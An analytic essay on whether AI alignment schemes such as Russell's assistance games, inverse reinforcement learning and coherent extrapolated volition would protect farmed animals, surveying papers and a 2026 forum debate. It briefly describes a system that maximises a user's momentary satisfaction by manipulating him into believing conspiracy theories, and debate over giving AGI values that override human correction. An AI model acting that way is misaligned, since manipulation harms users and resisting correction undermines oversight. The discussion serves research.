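Many people enjoy eating meat but object to harming animals, which psychologists call the "meat paradox". In *The Role of Meat Consumption in the Denial of Moral Status and Mind to Meat Animals*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave participants either dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation to show concern for animals in general and rated the moral status of a cow lower. If a machine learns by asking people about animals, their answers may therefore depend on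 what they have just eaten.

A person can consistently buy caged eggs and vote to ban them. Imagine a town of 100 shoppers who each buy one carton a week. One shopper would pay 50 cents a week for the hens that supply one carton to live outdoors. Free-range eggs cost $2 more, so she buys caged. A ban would also cost her $2 a week, but it would move the hens that supply all 100 cartons outdoors, which is worth $50 to her. Unless she cares a lot about her neighbours' grocery bills, she should vote for the ban and keep buying caged eggs until it passes. A machine that accounted for prices and the effects of a vote could explain both choices by the 50 cents per carton, whereas the machines in the worked example treated one choice as evidence against the other.

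But this explanation assumes that she has a settled figure in mind. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot, and that these preferences depend on whether people are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. They also divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants and practical goals to identity and abstract values. A purchase may mostly reflect short-term wants, while a vote may mostly reflect abstract values. If so, averaging the two wouldn't reveal how much she cares, because she has no single level of concern to estimate.

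### What factory farms reveal

Since Russell counts artifacts and social structures as behaviour, the way people have arranged the world is also evidence of what they like. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have evidently avoided walking on it, and the robot should too.

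Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. In one test, a person called Alice tells a robot to go to a door but forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The algorithm considers the histories that could have led to the present state of the room, assuming that Alice chose noisily in the way described above, and looks for the preferences that make this state most probable. An intact vase is much more likely if Alice dislikes breaking vases, so the robot goes round it. In another test, the algorithm was given a state with two apples in a basket, and the robot went on to pick more without being told to. The tests used small grid worlds, and the programmers specified in advance how each world worked and which of its features might matter.

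Billions of hens live in cages. Because cages don't appear by accident, a machine would conclude that people want something cages provide, but it might not be able to tell what. In one test of an algorithm that makes this kind of inference, Alice had used one of her two batteries to keep a toy train running. The algorithm inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, because the two preferences explained the missing battery almost equally well. A machine might likewise infer from the cages that people want cheap eggs or that they want hens confined. If somebody found a way to produce cheap eggs without cages, a machine that thought people wanted hens confined would keep the cages anyway.

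The machine's conclusion would also depend on how long it assumed people had been shaping their surroundings. When the algorithm assumed that Alice had been at work for 100 steps, her two apples suggested that she didn't much want apples, since she had had time to pick many more. By the same logic, each further decade of cages would count as evidence that people don't mind them. But the cages may also persist because political campaigns are slow and many shoppers have never seen inside a battery shed.

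For some animals, the state of the world gives almost no evidence of whether people care about them. Shah and colleagues placed one vase where Alice would never have walked, and the robot broke it because its survival was no sign that she cared about it. The robot spared the vase when the algorithm allowed for the possibility that Alice had started somewhere else. Similarly, hardly anyone has had the chance to harm animals on the deep-sea floor, so a machine that learned only from their survival would have no reason to protect them when it began mining there.

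Animal shelters, bird feeders and laws against cruelty would suggest more concern for animals. A machine that looked at all the evidence would probably conclude that people care a lot about dogs and garden birds and very little about hens.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites this research to support the claim that a machine will generally avoid changing things whose value to people it doesn't know. That caution would protect a battery farm as well as a river full of salmon. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that preferences inferred in this way usually favour the status quo.

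### Motives and conduct

People lie, steal and keep hens in cages, so a machine that learns from them might do the same. *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, raised this worry after its author heard Russell's lectures. One commenter replied that the machine is supposed to learn what motivates people's behaviour, which doesn't require it to behave as they do.

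Russell gives the same answer in *Human Compatible*, with the example of an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's education. A machine that watched him would learn that he wants his children to do well, rather than learning to take bribes itself. It would look for ways to help him that don't make other people worse off.

Inferring motives is a good answer to the worry that a machine would copy human behaviour, and it helps hens to some extent. Most people who buy caged eggs want a cheap breakfast and don't want hens to suffer, so a machine that inferred this motive could look for another way to provide the breakfast. But the machine gives direct weight to the people who pay the bribes and none to the hen, so it might still choose the cage even if it inferred everyone's motives perfectly. Some motives also can't be separated from the harm, as when a hunter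 enjoys the kill itself.

### Which preferences should count

A machine that infers a shopper's preferences perfectly could still act on the wrong ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things that designers might align an AI system with. In the table, a householder sends a machine out for eggs.

| Target | What the machine does | Which eggs it buys |
|---|---|---|
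| Instructions | What she tells it to do | The cheapest, if she said "the cheapest" |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | The cheapest that aren't cracked |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Caged, if that is what she usually buys |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Whatever she would choose if she knew how the hens lived |
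| Interest or well-being | What is best for her | Whichever are healthiest for her |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Free-range, if she or her society thinks cages are wrong |

Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences deserve any authority, because people want things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, and learn to want less when they have had little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, for much the same reasons.

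Informed preferences would help the shopper deceived by the picture of a meadow. But Gabriel points out that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, so a well-informed shopper might still not care about hens. Somebody must also decide which information to include. Visits to a battery shed and to a family that can barely afford food would both inform her, but would probably change her preferences in opposite directions.

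Russell accepts that people don't fully know their own preferences. He told Preposterous Universe that he had never tried durian, a fruit some people love and others can't bear, so he didn't know whether he would like it. A shopper who has never seen a shed of battery hens may be just as unsure how much it would upset her. A machine couldn't learn this by watching her buy eggs, because she doesn't know it herself.

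Gabriel discusses animals only under the last two targets. He asks whether the interests that count should include those of animals, and notes that a machine aligned with values could take account of animal welfare. He thinks it makes sense to align AI with principles that rest on people's values. This would help hens when a householder believes cages are wrong but buys caged eggs anyway, because her belief would count even when she ignored it, but it would not help hens in a society that saw nothing wrong with cages.

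Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. In their account, a person first judges her options by separate standards, such as cost and kindness, then weighs those standards against one another where she can before deciding. Her preference results from this process and may differ between settings. They also object that expected utility theory covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences to have, including "why and how to value human and animal lives".

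Russell has a partial reply, because he uses "preferences" broadly enough to include a person's values. But a machine may still be unable to infer those values from what that person buys.

As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. They suggest that a good assistant might refuse a request to directly harm others. This leaves open whether "others" includes hens. Hens also have a stake in the standards for a machine that buys eggs, but they can't negotiate them.

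### Preferences that the machine can change

Most of these methods assume that the shopper's preferences don't change while the machine learns about them. Russell told Preposterous Universe that he finds changing preferences one of the hardest conceptual problems in his programme. If what someone wants today for tomorrow differs from what she will want tomorrow, it isn't clear which preference the machine should satisfy.

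*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, replaces the fixed θ with one that can change at every step, partly because of what the machine does. In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores 100. If the system maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment, and runs for more than two steps, its best policy is to convert him.

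The shopper's egg purchases can't even show which way such a machine would push her. So far the free-range carton has had a payoff of θ − 5 and the caged carton a payoff of −3, which treats concern as pleasure at the thought of hens outdoors. If concern is instead distress at the thought of hens in cages, the payoffs are −5 and −3 − θ. The free-range carton is better by θ − 2 in both cases, so she buys the same eggs. But if concern is pleasure, her best carton is worth −1 to her when θ is 4 and −3 when θ is 0, so the machine gains by making her care. If concern is distress, her best carton is worth −5 when θ is 4 and −3 when θ is 0, so the machine gains by making her stop caring.

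Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences to satisfy, and found faults in all of them. A machine that goes by her initial preferences may keep them from changing, so if she started out indifferent to hens, it might work to keep her that way. A machine that goes by her final preferences has the most freedom to reshape them. It could instead use the preferences she would have developed without it, but then it couldn't help her improve on them. Designers could also select one set of preferences as correct, but then someone has to make a moral judgement about which set that is. Carroll and colleagues include in this group Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI do what humans would agree they want if they knew more and reasoned better.

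One of their own proposals allows the machine to act only if every set of preferences the person might come to have ranks the result at least as high as doing nothing. Suppose the shopper could end up with a θ of either 0 or 4 and will buy caged eggs if the machine does nothing. The machine can then look for free-range eggs at $3, since she wouldn't object to those in either case. It can't pay $5 for them, because with a θ of 0 she would rather keep the $2. If there are no free-range eggs at $3, the machine must do nothing, and she goes on buying caged eggs.

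## The case for counting animals directly

Some of Russell's critics want an animal's interests to have direct weight in an AI system's objective, so that the animal counts even if nobody cares about it. Three papers from 2021 to 2023 make most of the case, and only one answers Russell by name. The other two address AI ethics as a field and the usual definition of AI alignment as making AI systems pursue human goals and values.

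### Equal consideration and the scale of AI's effects

In 2022 the philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argued that AI ethics should cover animals. Their first premise is that a being has moral status if it can feel pain and pleasure. They think vertebrates can, because vertebrates share much of their evolutionary history with humans, have similar nervous systems, and show fewer signs of pain after a painkiller. They also find the evidence for octopuses convincing, but they are less sure about most other invertebrates.

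The second premise is the principle of equal consideration of similar interests. If a cut hurts a pig about as much as it would hurt a person, the pig's interest in avoiding the cut counts as much as the person's, and discounting it because of the pig's species would be speciesist. The principle doesn't make all lives equally valuable, because some beings may have more to lose by dying. In the village with one hen, the hen's direct weight m would be 1 under this principle, ten times the weight needed to keep her out of the cage, assuming that her welfare and the villagers' are on the same scale.

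The third premise is that AI affects enormous numbers of animals. Some systems are designed to deal with animals, such as those that monitor chickens or milk cows. Self-driving cars will encounter them by accident, and vehicles already kill an estimated 89 to 340 million birds a year in the United States. Other systems affect animals indirectly by changing what people do to them, for instance by recommending videos of cruelty, or by predicting whether a chemical is toxic so that nobody has to test it on rats. The largest numbers are in factory farming, which kills more than 70 billion mammals and birds and nearly 100 billion fish each year.

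Singer and Tse thought AI could become standard in factory farming within a decade or two. It might detect disease earlier, but they thought it more likely that farmers who could monitor their animals more closely would crowd more of them into each shed. By lowering costs, AI could also help factory farms compete for longer with plant-based meat and meat grown from cells.

Most of this argument holds without the second premise. Singer and Tse address the argument to anyone who thinks that animals matter to some extent, even if less than people. The village example supports them, since the argument holds there even if the hen's interests get far less than equal weight.

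Singer and Tse also counted how often AI ethics mentions animals. Of 68 statements of principle from governments, companies and other bodies, two included animals, by referring to "sentient beings", while about a fifth gave humans a central place or implied that only humans matter. Of 71 university courses, one touched on wildlife preservation and none discussed AI's effects on animals. Among hundreds of papers, they found four that dealt with those effects in a general way, including one by Andrea Owe and Seth Baum. These counts show that the field neglected animals, but whether that was wrong depends on the first two premises.

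### Learning ethics from people who buy factory-farmed meat

In 2018 Wu and Lin proposed a method for teaching ethics to machines that assumes most people normally behave ethically. Singer and Tse reply that this assumption fails at least for animals, because most people buy factory-farmed products when they can find and afford them. A system that learns from human approval has the same problem, because it learns its teachers' attitudes. To test this, Singer and Tse questioned Delphi, a research prototype trained on 1.7 million ethical judgements. Delphi rated killing a dog or a cat as wrong and killing a chicken, a pig or a cow as okay.

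This objection applies only partly to Russell's machine, which tries to infer people's motives rather than copy their behavior. But the machine would still use shopping habits as evidence of how much people care about hens.

Singer and Tse come closest to Russell's design in a remark about off-switches. Animals normally don't know the switch exists, so they can't use it to protect themselves or to show the machine what they want.

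None of this is a critique of assistance games. Tse, who posts on LessWrong as Fai, explained in *Peter Singer's first published piece on AI* (Fai, 2022) that the paper left out alignment to stay close to the usual conversation in AI ethics and to suit its funders, two organizations at Princeton. He still thought alignment was relevant, and argued that if AI affects many animals and those effects matter, there may be a case for aligning AI with all sentient beings. He wouldn't call a system aligned if it served only humans.

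The reader Tse was answering had complained that the paper ignored extinction, the most significant effect misaligned AI would have on animals. Tse replied that most animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, so extinction could be good for them. The reader also wanted AI to represent the interests of all moral patients. People who agree that animals should count directly can therefore still want nearly opposite things done for them.

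### The charge of speciesism

Ziesche (2021), in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, proposes widening the definition of AI alignment to include the goals and values of animals. He cites the Asilomar Principles, guidelines from leading AI researchers, which call for highly autonomous systems to align with human values and mention no others. A European Commission expert group wrote in its draft ethics guidelines that AI developers might have to avoid harming animals, but it removed the passage from the final version.

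Ziesche starts from the fact that many animals can suffer. If designers ignore their interests, a powerful system might harm or exterminate them while pursuing another goal. Yudkowsky similarly warns that a machine may neither love nor hate humans but could use their atoms for something else. Ziesche concludes that protecting only humans from this danger would be speciesism.

Under the definition he takes from the philosopher Oscar Horta, only unjustified disadvantage is speciesist. Animals' capacity to suffer doesn't show that aligning AI with humans alone is unjustified, because someone can accept that animals suffer and still argue that a human-only objective keeps powerful machines under control. The warning about atoms also applies less well to Russell's machine than to one that is indifferent to everybody, at least for dogs and other well-loved animals.

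Ziesche also thinks AI systems could look after animals better than people do, partly because people want meat, milk, leather and land. This conflict of interest counts against relying on indirect weight, which makes a hen's interests depend on the people who profit from caging her.

### The company head's will

*Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret, 2023) is the most direct answer to Russell. Moret mainly criticizes Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), but he also cites Russell's claims that far-sighted machines would help animals and that machines shouldn't care about animals more than people do. He says similar arguments apply to many other schemes for teaching a machine human values.

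He begins with Seth Baum's point that before a machine can learn anyone's values, its designers have to settle standing (whose values to include), measurement (how to identify them) and aggregation (how to combine them). They can't leave standing for the machine to work out, because its answer would depend on whom it consulted. A designer who tells the machine to ask people who should count has already decided to count people's opinions but not hens' interests.

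Moret then imagines two narrower versions of CEV. One extrapolates only the will of the head of the company that builds the machine, and the other only the wills of men. After long reflection, the company head or the men might come to care about everyone equally. Hardly anyone would accept either version on that basis, because there is a real chance that they would not, and everybody else would then have too little protection. Moret argues that animals are moral patients too. Under ordinary CEV, they count only as far as humans would care about them after reflection. The reason for rejecting the narrower versions is therefore also a reason for including animals.

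Russell can hardly dispute the first half of this argument, since he rejects robots that are loyal only to their owners. His design is also more vulnerable to the second half than Yudkowsky's CEV, because it works from people's actual preferences, while CEV uses the preferences they would have if they knew more and reasoned better.

Moret thinks the risk to animals is greater than the risk to women under the men-only scheme. People tend to care more about those who resemble them, and men resemble women far more than they resemble hens. Factory farms also show how badly people are prepared to treat animals. If men had treated women that way, nobody would trust men's reflection to correct the wrong.

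The stakes could also be higher. A civilization with superintelligent AI might spread wild animals to other planets, either deliberately or by accident on badly cleaned spacecraft, or run detailed simulations of nature whose inhabitants can suffer. Moret points out that a population of suffering wild animals can persist for a very long time without anybody maintaining it. Suffering humans, by contrast, would try to take control of whatever was hurting them and could say they were in pain.

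His alternative is to extrapolate the will of every sentient being, present and future. He admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel would want if it knew more and thought faster, but he expects that nearly any sentient being would want to escape intense suffering.

### Would human reflection be enough?

The first of several replies that Moret reports from Yudkowsky is that if animals ought to count, extrapolated humans would see this and the machine would act accordingly. This reply is strong because Moret presumably came to his view by learning facts and thinking about arguments, and CEV would have everyone do more of both. If a better-informed and more thoughtful humanity still wasn't persuaded, that would be some evidence against his view.

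Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that humanity would, on reflection, protect hens. If it would, giving hens standing makes little difference. Yudkowsky and Moret disagree about the other 10 per cent, where Moret's machine would protect hens against humanity's considered judgement. Yudkowsky treats that judgement as the best available guide to what hens are owed, while Moret treats it as the judgement of an interested party.

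Moret's argument seems stronger than the reply. As Gabriel observed, full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, so people who begin with little concern for hens could reflect flawlessly and still have little concern for them. Nobody can run the extrapolation to find out. However, the reply would be more persuasive if moral arguments tended to bring careful people into agreement, and Moret doesn't show that they don't.

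Yudkowsky also warns that animals' wills are so unlike human ones that including them could have results people would hate. A superintelligence might, for instance, take on a predator's taste for killing. Moret answers that the prey would be counted too, and that their desire not to suffer would weigh heavily against this. His answer is reassuring about mass suffering, but less so about other outcomes people might hate, because nobody knows much about what animals would want if their wills were extrapolated.

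Moret responds more briefly to two other objections. One is that we could be wrong about which beings deserve moral consideration. He answers that a real chance of sentience is reason enough to include a being, because a chance of harming it is worse than no chance. The other is that including only humans is simpler, and he answers that extrapolating a single person would be even simpler.

### The circularity objection

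When Moret posted his paper online, one reader called the argument circular. Moret wants to give animals standing in order to prevent astronomical suffering. But their pain is a reason to do so only if it already matters morally, which the reader took to be the point in dispute. Someone could just as consistently hold that animals have no moral worth.

Moret answered that he assumes animals matter, as contemporary moral philosophers almost universally do, and argues only for the further step from mattering to having standing. His argument is therefore not circular, and the step is substantive, because many people accept the assumption but reject the conclusion. Russell, for example, rejects it even though he thinks people probably give animals too little moral weight. But the paper gives readers who deny that animals matter no reason to accept its conclusion.

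Another reader posed a harder dilemma. If concern for animals is a human value, a machine that learns human values will find it. If it isn't, people have no reason to build it in. On the first point, the machine may find the concern and still overrule it, as it does in the village. On the second, people don't all share the same values. The five villagers who care about the hen do have a reason to want the machine to give her direct weight, and they can campaign for that as they would for any law. But this doesn't show why the other 95 should go along with them.

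### Fairness to people who disagree

Yudkowsky's reply about fairness supports the 95. Moret reports him as arguing that programmers shouldn't be "jerks", and that they would be if they built one group's concern for animals into a machine that affects everybody. Suppose the machine gives all 100 villagers an equal say. The five can use theirs to speak up for the hen. If the designers also give the hen a say of her own, they dilute everyone else's in favour of a cause they happen to share. Designers with a different cause, such as a religion, could do the same.

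Moret replies with a principle from democratic theory, that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to representation. Yudkowsky himself would include children, people who have never heard of AI, and people with disabilities too severe for them to express a view, although none of them can press their claims. Calling their inclusion fair and the hen's unfair assumes that the hen has no claim. Moret adds that designers in earlier centuries might have found it just as natural to leave out powerless humans.

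This shows that counting only humans isn't a neutral default. The practical problem remains, though, because people who disagree about who should count still have to live with the same machine, and they may fight over it. Moret concedes that a backlash could leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried to include them.

He has other practical doubts about his proposal. A system built to value digital minds might create many of them and then misjudge their suffering. If a programming error reversed the sign of the objective, the machine would pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wants, which would be worse than the same error in a less inclusive system. He therefore claims only that there are very strong reasons to give animals standing, and that other reasons might outweigh them.

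One of Moret's readers defended counting only humans as a bargain. People have to work together, and anyone who might be left out of a machine's objective has a motive to stop others from building it. "All humans" is a clear boundary that lets everyone feel safe, so it makes sense to include even isolated peoples who could never enforce their inclusion. Animals can't join the bargain or threaten to leave it.

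The argument explains why including all of humanity is prudent, but it makes people's standing depend on their power. Moret objected that a laboratory strong enough to ignore everyone else would then have no reason to include anyone but its own staff. The reader preferred a line around all humans for practical reasons, which such a laboratory would not have.

### Whom a tool serves

A defender of Russell could say that giving machines a human-only objective implies no judgement about what animals are worth, just as a lawyer who represents a tenant doesn't imply that the landlord has no interests. On this view, engineers could build machines to serve people while regarding hens as moral patients, and leave their protection to legislators and campaigners.

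This is a fair answer to anyone who infers contempt for animals from the design alone, but it is less reassuring about what the machine will do. Lawyers work under rules that protect the other side, and the landlord can hire a lawyer too. The hen has no machine of her own, and there may be no rule against the cage if most villagers don't mind it. Russell also doubts that laws would restrain a clever machine that served only its owner. For the same reason, a machine that served only humans might find ways to evade laws that protect animals.

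Other defenders accept that the design favours humans and see nothing wrong with that. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people may favour human beings simply because they are human, without needing a reason that would satisfy a neutral observer. One of Moret's readers made a similar appeal with a story about aliens. Suppose ten trillion aliens each dislike humanity's existence by 1 unit, and eight billion people each stand to lose 1,000 units by dying. The aliens' total of ten trillion exceeds humanity's eight trillion, so a machine that acted only on the sum of everyone's preferences would kill every human, an outcome few people would feel obliged to accept.

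However, the aliens could build a machine too. If it counted only aliens' preferences, humans would survive only as long as the aliens tolerated them, and would have good reason to want their own preferences given direct weight. The example also shows a problem with adding up preferences without limits, since a large enough human majority could dispose of a minority in the same way. Russell's proposal to disregard preferences for other people's harm would help in both cases if it covered everyone who could be harmed.

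Partiality also has limits within a single species. Parents may feed their own child before a neighbour's, but they may not injure the neighbour's child to save themselves two minutes. By the same reasoning, loyalty to humanity could justify giving a person much more weight than a hen, but it wouldn't justify giving the hen none. Singer and Tse note that even some philosophers who reject equal consideration, such as Roger Scruton, find factory farming indefensible.

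### The 2026 debate

Giving animals direct weight would matter less in practice if animals did well whenever humans did. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, held its *AGI & Animals Debate Week* from 23 to 29 March 2026 on the motion "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work.

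Toby Tremlett, the organizer, collected voters' reasons in a thread in *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026). Steven Rouk, a participant, described the final vote as leaning slightly towards disagreement. One cluster of voters mostly disagreed and another slightly agreed, while few mostly agreed. The votes are hard to interpret. Jim Buhler voted 0 per cent, but he meant that nobody has good grounds for believing the motion or its opposite. Michael Dickens put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 70 per cent, which was also the poll's definition of "probably", so he wondered whether to vote in the exact middle.

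Peter Wildeford distinguished two readings of the motion. The first is that whatever makes AGI good for humans also makes it good for animals. He doubted this, because a system trained to imitate the human values of around 2025 wouldn't automatically adopt better ones. The second is that a world where things have gone well for humans will probably be rich and technologically advanced, and may abandon factory farming for economic reasons. Only the first reading bears on Russell's design, because it concerns the machine's objective. On the second, animals would benefit from cheap meat substitutes even if the machine gave them no weight.

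Opponents of the motion appealed most often to history. Industrialization made people richer and led to factory farming, and several voters saw no reason why AGI should be different. Erich Grunewald accepted the history but expected the trend to reverse. He thought that people's attitudes to animals had improved, but that cheaper meat production had so far outweighed the improvement. In his view, the alternatives have more room to get cheaper or tastier than meat from animals does, so at some point people should be able to act on their better attitudes with little sacrifice. Another voter couldn't imagine a process of reflection that would reach the wrong answer on animal welfare, which is close to Yudkowsky's first reply.

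Many voters feared that AGI would fix today's values in place. Russell's machine is less vulnerable to this, because it is supposed to follow people's preferences as they change. But it would be fully exposed to another worry, the spread of wild animals to other planets. A participant called Jo expected animals to do well in most futures, whether AGI obeyed humans or escaped their control, but thought that the bad futures were much worse than the good ones were good. Jo put the chance that an AGI beyond human control would spread animals to other planets at 0.1 per cent or less, and the chance for a human-friendly one at least ten times as high. If this spread would be a thousand times as bad as the usual outcome is good, a 1 per cent chance of it outweighs the other 99 per cent by about ten to one. Jo held this conclusion tentatively, and it depends on the assumption that most wild animals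 have bad lives.

In Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* (2026), animal welfare researcher Hannah McKay listed five ways human prosperity under AGI might benefit animals. People might widen their moral concern, spend more money on animals, replace farms with new technology, or build better institutions. Or AGI itself might conclude that animals' suffering deserves heavy weight and act on that unprompted. Russell's design rules out this last possibility because his machine has no objective except human preferences. He relies heavily on people widening their moral concern, but McKay pointed out that rich societies have industrialized their farming while expressing more concern for animals.

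The organizer picked out five of the debate's 18 posts in *Best of*. In one, Simon Eckerström Liedholm put the chance that an AGI that was good for humans would also be good for wild animals at 30 per cent. In another, Aidan Kankyoku argued for treating animal welfare as part of AI alignment. Kankyoku had put the chance of a good outcome for animals at 70 per cent in Tremlett's thread, but thought this was too low to skip alignment work specifically for animals. People can therefore disagree widely about the motion and still agree that such work is needed.

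At the symposium, Tremlett and Alistair Stewart discussed whether that work should give AGI values that favour animals. Stewart thought this might be better for animals than a machine that accepts correction and follows orders, because most people giving the orders would care less about animals than the staff of the AI company Anthropic seem to. Tremlett replied that he had more confidence in the machine that accepts correction in the long run, because present values are probably wrong and people need time to improve them. Stewart saw the sense in this but worried that people might use such a machine in ways that prevented anyone from ever giving it better values.

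## Animals as parties to an assistance game

Moret argues that animals should have standing but doesn't describe a machine that would give it to them. An assistance game could do so if an animal can fill or share the role of principal, and if people can still switch the machine off afterwards.

### What the game requires of a principal

The definition of an assistance game does not require the principal to be human. A principal needs only some actions, a payoff and a hidden parameter θ that affects its behaviour, and a hen has all three. Laidlaw and colleagues model the person in their game as a rule that picks an action from the current state and θ, with no memory of earlier moves. This model describes a hen about as well as it describes a human builder.

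An assistance game is expected to go well partly because the person teaches the machine. A principal who doesn't know that a machine is watching won't teach it anything on purpose.

| What a human principal does | Whether an animal can do it |
|---|---|
| Has a payoff | Yes, if it is sentient |
| Acts on that payoff | Yes, within the options people leave it |
| Teaches the machine | Rarely; a dog may lead its owner to the door, but a hen doesn't act for a machine's instruction |
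| Corrects the machine | Only in simple ways, such as walking off or refusing food; it can't review a plan |
| Misreports its payoff | Seldom on purpose, though a dog can learn to whine for food it doesn't need |

Animals sometimes mislead observers. A plover drags one wing to lure a fox from her nest, and a robot that came too close might infer that she was injured.

No published work appears to build an assistance game in which an animal has a payoff of its own. The recent games of Laidlaw and colleagues and of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues each have one human and one assistant. *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* discusses how AI systems might extract animals' values and combine them with human ones, but it doesn't set up a game. On the practical side, *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, a 2026 post from the animal advocacy group Anima International, instead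 proposes training language models on many specific decisions, such as a purchasing agent choosing higher-welfare eggs when the extra cost is reasonable.

### Several principals who disagree

An animal would rarely be a machine's only principal, because people build the machines and pay for them. The relevant model is therefore the multi-principal assistance game. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) introduced it for several humans. Each of N people has a private payoff function, which the machine infers from their behavior. The machine tries to maximize some combination of these functions, such as the sum of the payoffs or the lowest payoff.

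With this change, the machine and each person no longer have the same payoff. The machine pursues the total payoff while each person pursues her own share, so she may gain by misleading the machine about what she wants.

Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory, every rule for choosing among three or more possible outcomes either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards a voter for misrepresenting her preferences. Fickinger and colleagues treat each person's behaviour as a vote on what the machine should do. They show that the theorem applies whenever people care much more about what the machine will do later than about what they do while it observes them.

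The second version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives an efficient algorithm for working out how a person can best mislead a common form of inverse reinforcement learning to her own advantage. She exaggerates, acting as though she likes or dislikes something more than she does. In the first version's experiment, a simulated person shared a small grid with another who was always honest. She did best by being honest too when their tastes overlapped, but she did better by misleading the machine when the other person valued something she didn't care about.

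The proposed remedy is to make lying expensive. Before the machine acts, people do some real work, and they keep whatever that work earns them. If β is the importance of the work's direct results relative to the machine's later actions, each person maximizes

β × (payoff from her own work) + (payoff from what the machine then does).

When β is large enough, a person loses more by lying than they could gain, so honest work is the best strategy whatever the others do. A modest β also reduces how often lying can help. For a plurality vote with three voters and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a voter can benefit from lying under a third of all possible payoff functions if β is 0, and under a ninth if β is 1. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and began repeating racist remarks within a day. They argue that the pranksters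 would have had something to lose if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

By this standard a hen is an excellent principal, because she takes a dust bath for its own sake and not to influence what a machine does later. But people may exaggerate their preferences, and she can't do the same in response. If the hen in the village has a direct weight of 0.3, the cage has a total value of −0.2 and the machine leaves her outside. If the 95 villagers who don't care about her acted as though cheap eggs were worth slightly more than twice their real value to them, the machine would build the cage.

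Honest choices alone don't guarantee the best outcome either. Suppose a farmer values three ways of running a shed at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and a hen values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second way is a compromise worth 0.8 in total, while each party's favourite is worth only 0.6. But neither party ever chooses the compromise, so a machine that watches their first choices never learns how good it is. In Fickinger and colleagues' procedure, the machine works with each person in turn and grants an action only if that person hasn't already chosen it, which leads people to choose options in order of preference. With M options, the ratio of the best possible total to the expected total then grows no faster than √(M log M). A hen could take part in this procedure without understanding it.

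### The hen as a player

One way to include the hen is to treat her like the human player, as someone whose moves respond to the machine's. But it is hard to decide what the machine should infer from her moves.

Suppose she can walk to a tray of dry litter or a patch of grass. She can dust-bathe only in the litter but can forage equally well in either, so when she wants to forage she picks at random. The machine gives dust-bathing a prior probability of 0.25, and she walks to the litter. By Bayes' rule the probability rises to (2 × 0.25) / (2 × 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.4, so the machine still rates foraging as more likely. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found the same problem with their block shapes. They call it an inference ceiling, and it remains even if she chooses more reliably.

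A person would get past the ceiling by teaching the machine. She would go to the grass whenever she wanted to forage, so a walk to the litter could only mean that she wanted to dust-bathe. A hen that wants to forage still goes to the litter half the time, and a machine that expected her to teach would then become certain, wrongly, that she wanted to dust-bathe. The machine therefore has to know which of its principals teach. When a principal doesn't, watching for longer partly makes up for it, since a second walk to the litter raises the probability of dust-bathing to 0.57, but this helps little with decisions the machine must make early.

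Making the hen a full player also raises the question of whose beliefs the machine should use. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study a machine whose principals disagree about the facts. Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Splitting it gives each 20, but each expects 27 if the whole cake goes to whoever turns out to be right. Critch and Russell prove that a machine must settle bets like this one for its policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. The machine therefore gives more weight over time to the principals whose beliefs predict best.

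Shifting weight toward the principals whose beliefs better predict what is observed would be very bad for the hen. If she and the villagers began with equal weight, and three successive observations each had a probability of 0.9 by the villagers' beliefs and 0.3 by hers, the villagers would end up with 27 times her weight. The argument for shifting weight is that every principal would accept the bet beforehand, but a hen can't do that. It would be fairer to evaluate everyone's payoff using the machine's beliefs. The weights then stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the hen is no longer a player in the full sense.

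### The hen as a beneficiary

In the simpler design, the machine plays the game only with people. It adds the animal's welfare to its objective with a weight of m and watches her for evidence of what that welfare consists of. She doesn't need to know about any of this.

The inference part of this design is old. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell suggested modelling animal behaviour as a use for inverse reinforcement learning when he introduced the technique. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that scientists have since used it that way. Their aim was to understand the animals, but a machine could use the same kind of estimate to serve the animals.

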